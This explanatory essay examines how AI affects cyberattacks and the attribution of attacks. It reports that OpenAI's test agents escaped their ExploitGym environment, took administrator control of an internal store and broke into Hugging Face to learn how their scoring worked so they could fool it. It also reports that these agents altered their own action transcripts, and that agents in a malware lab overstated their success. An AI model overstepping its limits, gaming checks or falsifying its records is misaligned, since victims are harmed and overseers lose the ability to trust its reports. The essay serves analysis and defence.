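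The case Amazon reported is the best supported of the criminal ones, because the attackers had left their plans, code and notes on a publicly accessible server. Their notes show that they failed repeatedly against victims that had installed security updates or closed unnecessary connections. The attackers could not fix a failed attack, and usually moved on to an easier victim.

GAO's second case, from June 2026, is an "AI-powered malware lab" built to evade detection. A Help Net Security headline from that month, *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), has nearly the same wording. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* first reported the lab. A hacker had set up a small network of virtual machines and assigned AI agents to read published security research, turn it into attack techniques and test the results against three companies' security products.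 The agents produced nearly 80 pieces of test malware. They reported many failures at first and almost complete success later.

Sophos was more cautious than GAO's summary suggests. Its analysts found that people had directed and reviewed the work, and that the lab's records did not necessarily support the success the agents reported. They linked the project to known ransomware and data theft but did not describe any particular victim of the lab's malware. Sophos discovered the lab because files on one of the lab's machines set off alerts in Sophos software.

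### How much AI added

*A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who broke into 14 companies. AI agents carried out most of the operation, although the beginner's mistakes left serious gaps in it. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot to collect thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (EconoTimes, 2026). Experts convened by the US National Academies expect AI to favor attackers in the near term because it reduces the time and expertise an attack requires.

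Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. This is limited evidence of a trend, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyze and acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise. An account can also score well above zero without having attacked anyone, since the points are added rather than multiplied.

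The same study gives sceptics some support. Most users got help with preparation. About two-thirds of the 832 had a model help them write malware, but only 54, or 6.5%, used one to move between machines inside a network. The firewall attackers did use AI inside their victims' networks, but they got in through weak passwords, and routine security updates often stopped them. In the sceptics' view, AI has mainly helped criminals exploit organizations faster when those organizations were already neglecting their defenses.

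That is probably right about most of the published cases, but it doesn't follow that AI made little difference. The harm from a weak or stolen password depends on whether somebody tries it and whether they know what to do next. Criminals were using simple scripts to guess passwords long before chatbots existed, so the firewall attackers might have broken into many of the same 600 firewalls without AI. It is much less likely that people who could not fix their own tools would have gone on to copy whole credential databases. AI therefore made these organizations more vulnerable, even though the underlying weakness was old.

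The extortion and both of GAO's cases came before the models that broke into the Zero Energy test network, so failures against well-maintained systems in early 2026 are a poor guide to what attackers can do by December.

### The limits of incident reports

Nobody has a count of all attacks that involve AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to estimate the number against large financial firms and found no public source with complete data. Any count would also depend on how "involve" is defined, and that study includes any use of AI in support of an attack, however minor.

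The public record consists mostly of what companies choose to publish. AI developers can monitor how their own services are used, but not how attackers use models that they download and run on their own computers. Security companies can see their customers' networks, but they also have products to sell. Victims often prefer not to disclose attacks. Several experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key problem for defenders.

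Public databases don't fill the gap, because they depend on media coverage. They miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large companies in the English-speaking world, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in a year. That figure would go up if hackers who were already active started to use AI, even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

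Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that incident reports "rarely allow for confident attribution" of trends to their causes, since a rise in attacks might come from AI, from better detection or from something unrelated. For the trends of 2024 and 2025, they judged it very likely that AI had contributed to the growth in phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and deepfakes. They thought AI's part in the theft of data and passwords was limited and probably secondary, although some of the thieves would have been unlikely to attack without it.

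Their report, published in February 2026, said no one had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. That statement went out of date in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

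## Has AI made it harder to tell who is behind an attack?

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026, its staff had worked out much of what the agents had done, but neither they nor OpenAI knew who the agents belonged to. The case is probably the best-documented test so far of Clapper's second judgement, that wider use of AI would bring "difficulty in ascertaining attribution".

### How investigators identify an attacker

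Investigators usually begin with technical traces. They compare the malicious code with code from earlier attacks, check whether a known group has used the same servers, and look for habits, such as the hours a group works or the order in which it takes over machines. Then they add other kinds of evidence. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) lists public sources, leaked documents, traces of language and culture, and the political context. Intelligence agencies may also have informants or intercepted messages. A match with a known group gives investigators a suspect, but they may still have to find out which people carried out the attack and whether a government ordered it.

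A single well-supported attribution takes weeks of an analyst's time, according to Ciocarlie and colleagues, and few analysts know both computer forensics and the relevant languages and regions. Attackers also plant false flags, which are clues that point to someone else. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea forged the record of the tools used to build their malware, copying one from North Korean malware. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the record did not match the rest of the program. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

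### What the agencies expected in 2015 and 2016

In the 2015 assessment, a year before the AI passage, the agencies were fairly optimistic about identifying attackers. Clapper told Congress that most hackers could no longer assume they would go undetected or, if detected, stay anonymous. His examples included the US indictment of five Chinese army officers in May 2014. But he also wrote that forensic attribution often took a long time, which encouraged further attacks. It was often difficult to tell government hackers from private ones in the same country, since the two sometimes worked together or used similar tools.

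The 2016 assessment discusses attribution under the heading "Accountability". The agencies expected investigators to keep improving, and thought that links to known tools or infrastructure might sometimes allow quick attribution. But they also expected better tradecraft, proxies and cover organizations to delay confident attribution of state-sponsored operations. As an example of the problem, Clapper noted on the same page that private experts had found some continued hacking from China after Beijing promised in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets, but had not verified that the state was behind it.

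### How AI could hide an attacker

Programmers have recognizable styles. In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015), Aylin Caliskan-Islam and colleagues matched programs to the right author among 1,600 contestants in a coding competition 94% of the time. Hackers who get a model to write the code leave fewer traces of their own style. Ciocarlie and colleagues think that agents may soon be able to rewrite a program thoroughly without changing what it does. They present this as a way for companies to protect their software, but virus writers have used cruder versions since the 1990s. Such rewriting would make new malware harder to match with old.

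Clues from language are weakening too. Clumsy phrasing in a ransom note once hinted at the writer's native language, but chatbots can write fluently in most major languages. A criminal could also easily have one imitate the typical mistakes of speakers from another country.

AI may also increase the number of suspects. A large, skillful campaign used to give investigators some reason to suspect a government. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a page in the anonymous online reference ai-era.pages.dev, describes a single operator who used two AI services against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. Such an operation would previously have taken a team. If one person can do this, investigators can infer much less from the scale of an attack.

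AI could weaken a clue by making it easier to imitate. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators think there is a 20% chance that a certain group is responsible for an attack. They then find a coding habit that appears in 60% of the group's malware but only 5% of everyone else's, which raises the chance to 75%. If imitation with AI made the habit appear in 30% of other malware, the same discovery would raise the chance to only 33%.

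### How AI could expose an attacker

Someone who uses a commercial AI service for an attack leaves the company a record of what they asked for and when, along with account details and network addresses. Before, investigators rarely saw an attacker's planning in such detail. The records are less useful if the attacker works through a stolen account, and there may be no records if the attacker runs a downloaded model.

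AI can also speed up the investigation. Ciocarlie and colleagues suggest that agents could collect evidence, propose suspects and point out where the case is weak or contradictory. That would let investigators attribute many more attacks at a fraction of the present cost, but they did not test the proposal.

### Two experiments

In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), Tamas Bisztray and colleagues tested whether AI-written code has a style of its own. They collected 32,000 C programs written by eight language models and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each one. When choosing among five models, it was right about 95% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It distinguished two closely related OpenAI models with about 97% accuracy.

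The classifier identifies which AI model wrote the code, but that model may have millions of users. Investigators would mainly use the result to decide which company's records to ask for.

In another experiment, Kanwal, Noor and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Threat Hunting*, gathered written reports about past attacks and used software to find sets of terms that describe an attacker's methods. They then trained five types of machine-learning model to identify the group behind an attack from those terms. The best model was right 95.35% of the time, with a false positive rate of 2%. Earlier systems they reviewed had reached 94% accuracy with 36 attacker groups and 86.5% with 12.

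These figures probably overstate how much such software would help with a new attack. Human analysts had already investigated the incidents and described the methods in words, which is much of the work. The software learned from their conclusions, so it would learn their mistakes too. Such a classifier can choose only among the groups in its training data, so it would attribute a new group's attack to one of those.

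### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic had an unusually good view of the attackers it described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, it noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and began a ten-day investigation. It found that hackers had directed the agent against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The hackers had told Claude they worked for a security firm and were doing legitimate testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a handful of important decisions.

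Anthropic concluded with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The hackers had relied mainly on open-source tools that anyone can obtain, so comparing code would have revealed little. Anthropic's report did not explain the basis for the attribution. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the news site CyberScoop that the hackers' infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of known Chinese state groups, and that their targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers had also kept Chinese office hours and taken weekends off.

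The office hours are a clue only because people were still giving instructions. An agent working unsupervised through the night would not leave such a pattern, and a careful group could fake one.

Several security specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little. Kevin Beaumont, a well-known researcher, criticized the company for publishing no indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file fingerprints that let other defenders search their own systems for the same intruder. Without them, outsiders could not check whether the infrastructure overlapped with that of earlier Chinese operations. Klein's account partly answers the complaint by explaining the company's reasoning, but it contains nothing outsiders could verify.

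This sort of secrecy predates AI. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it withheld some of its evidence to protect its sources, and some security experts doubted the conclusion. If Anthropic is right, its case counts somewhat against the 2016 judgement. The hackers' reliance on AI gave an American company a record of their work, and the company publicly named a sponsor within about two months of noticing them.

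### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the source

OpenAI's agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July 2026, and the intrusion ended two days later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that usually takes days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model, on the company's own computers.

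The analysis gave the investigators a timeline and a list of stolen credentials, but it did not show which model had driven the attack. They could not rule out a hijacked commercial model or a downloaded one. They did notice that the attack software seemed to come from a security research tool, which turned out to be a good clue.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, according to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to strange activity in its own research systems. At first they saw no connection with Hugging Face. They traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and found an outside storage account that agents had been using.

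That account contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI reported them on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record noted in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

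The match came nine days after the first command, which is quick compared with the weeks that Ciocarlie and colleagues give. The decisive evidence was conventional: stolen credentials, a shared account and a server name. But the investigators had help they could not expect in most cases. The agents' owner contacted the victim and exchanged information, which a foreign intelligence service would not have done.

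OpenAI could have prevented the delay. On 27 June its staff had found agents in an ExploitGym test using an internal store of software packages as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The responders on duty advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store. Staff shut the store down and blocked the paths the agents had used, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI has acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

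### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organization METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' messages and records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They did not examine how OpenAI identified its own agents, so the account of the match comes mainly from OpenAI.

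OpenAI said in July that its models broke in to get the solutions to the test. In their main correction to that account, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mostly to learn how the scoring worked, so they could fool it. Investigators therefore knew whose agents were responsible more than a month before anyone published a good explanation of the motive.

The same researchers found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify the transcripts of their own actions, and had succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated. The changes were small, and the agents meant to deceive the scorer rather than an investigator. But agents that can make a record show a different command from the one they ran could also mislead investigators and anyone else who relies on AI companies' records.

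There was also far too much material for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. In an account of the attack quoted by Fortune (2026), Hugging Face similarly wrote that AI agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Most of the 17,600 actions it counted had failed, but its analysts still had to separate them from the ones that mattered.

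Hugging Face also had to correct its first account of other parties' roles. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face clarified on 30 July that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test. Some of the agents' activity came from an outside program that an unknown third party had set up.

### Why naming OpenAI did not settle who was responsible

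In most hacking cases, the people to blame are those who carried out or ordered the attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. OpenAI described the agents' actions as unintended, and Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He argues that the company's practices violate a state law against unfair competition and amount to a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he wants court orders to change those practices, a penalty of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of any resulting profits. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which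 it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and he does not need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted it. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he told reporters (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

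The court has not yet ruled, and the technical report contains evidence for both sides. The 27 June warning supports Bonta, because staff knew that agents were misusing the package store and let the test continue. OpenAI can answer that it had blocked the routes it knew about, and that the agents later escaped through a separate, previously unknown flaw.

Investigators had solved most of this case by 20 July, if attribution only means naming the attacker. But if it also means deciding who should answer for the harm, AI has added a difficulty that the agencies did not describe in 2016. They were worried about governments that hide behind proxies, whereas in this case a company openly named its own agents but denied that it had meant them to attack anyone.

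### Has attribution become slower or less certain overall?

No published figures seem to show a trend in either direction. The FBI took less than four weeks to blame North Korea publicly for the Sony attack, while Anthropic took about two months with the espionage campaign and OpenAI took ten days with Hugging Face. Three cases are far too few for a comparison, especially since cases become well known partly because somebody solved them. Unsolved cases, such as the campaigns in the FBI's warning of December 2026, may be unsolved only because they are recent.

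To test whether AI has made attribution harder, researchers would need the dates of each intrusion, its discovery and its first attribution. They would also need the investigators' stated confidence, any later corrections and a record of what the attackers used AI for. The data would have to include cases that investigators never solved. Researchers could then compare attacks that relied on AI with similar attacks from the same years that did not. The comparison would still miss attackers who used AI without anyone noticing, and they may be the hardest to identify.

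A controlled experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could take attacks whose perpetrators are known, have a model rewrite the code and messages in half of them, and give them all to analysts who don't know which were rewritten. If the analysts were slower to identify the attackers in the rewritten half, or more often wrong, the difference would directly measure how well AI hides an attacker.

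Companies would have to share much more information for anyone to assemble the historical data. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and elsewhere ranked sharing information about incidents as the second most important priority for AI security. Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the answer for days, and they matched their evidence on the day they compared it.
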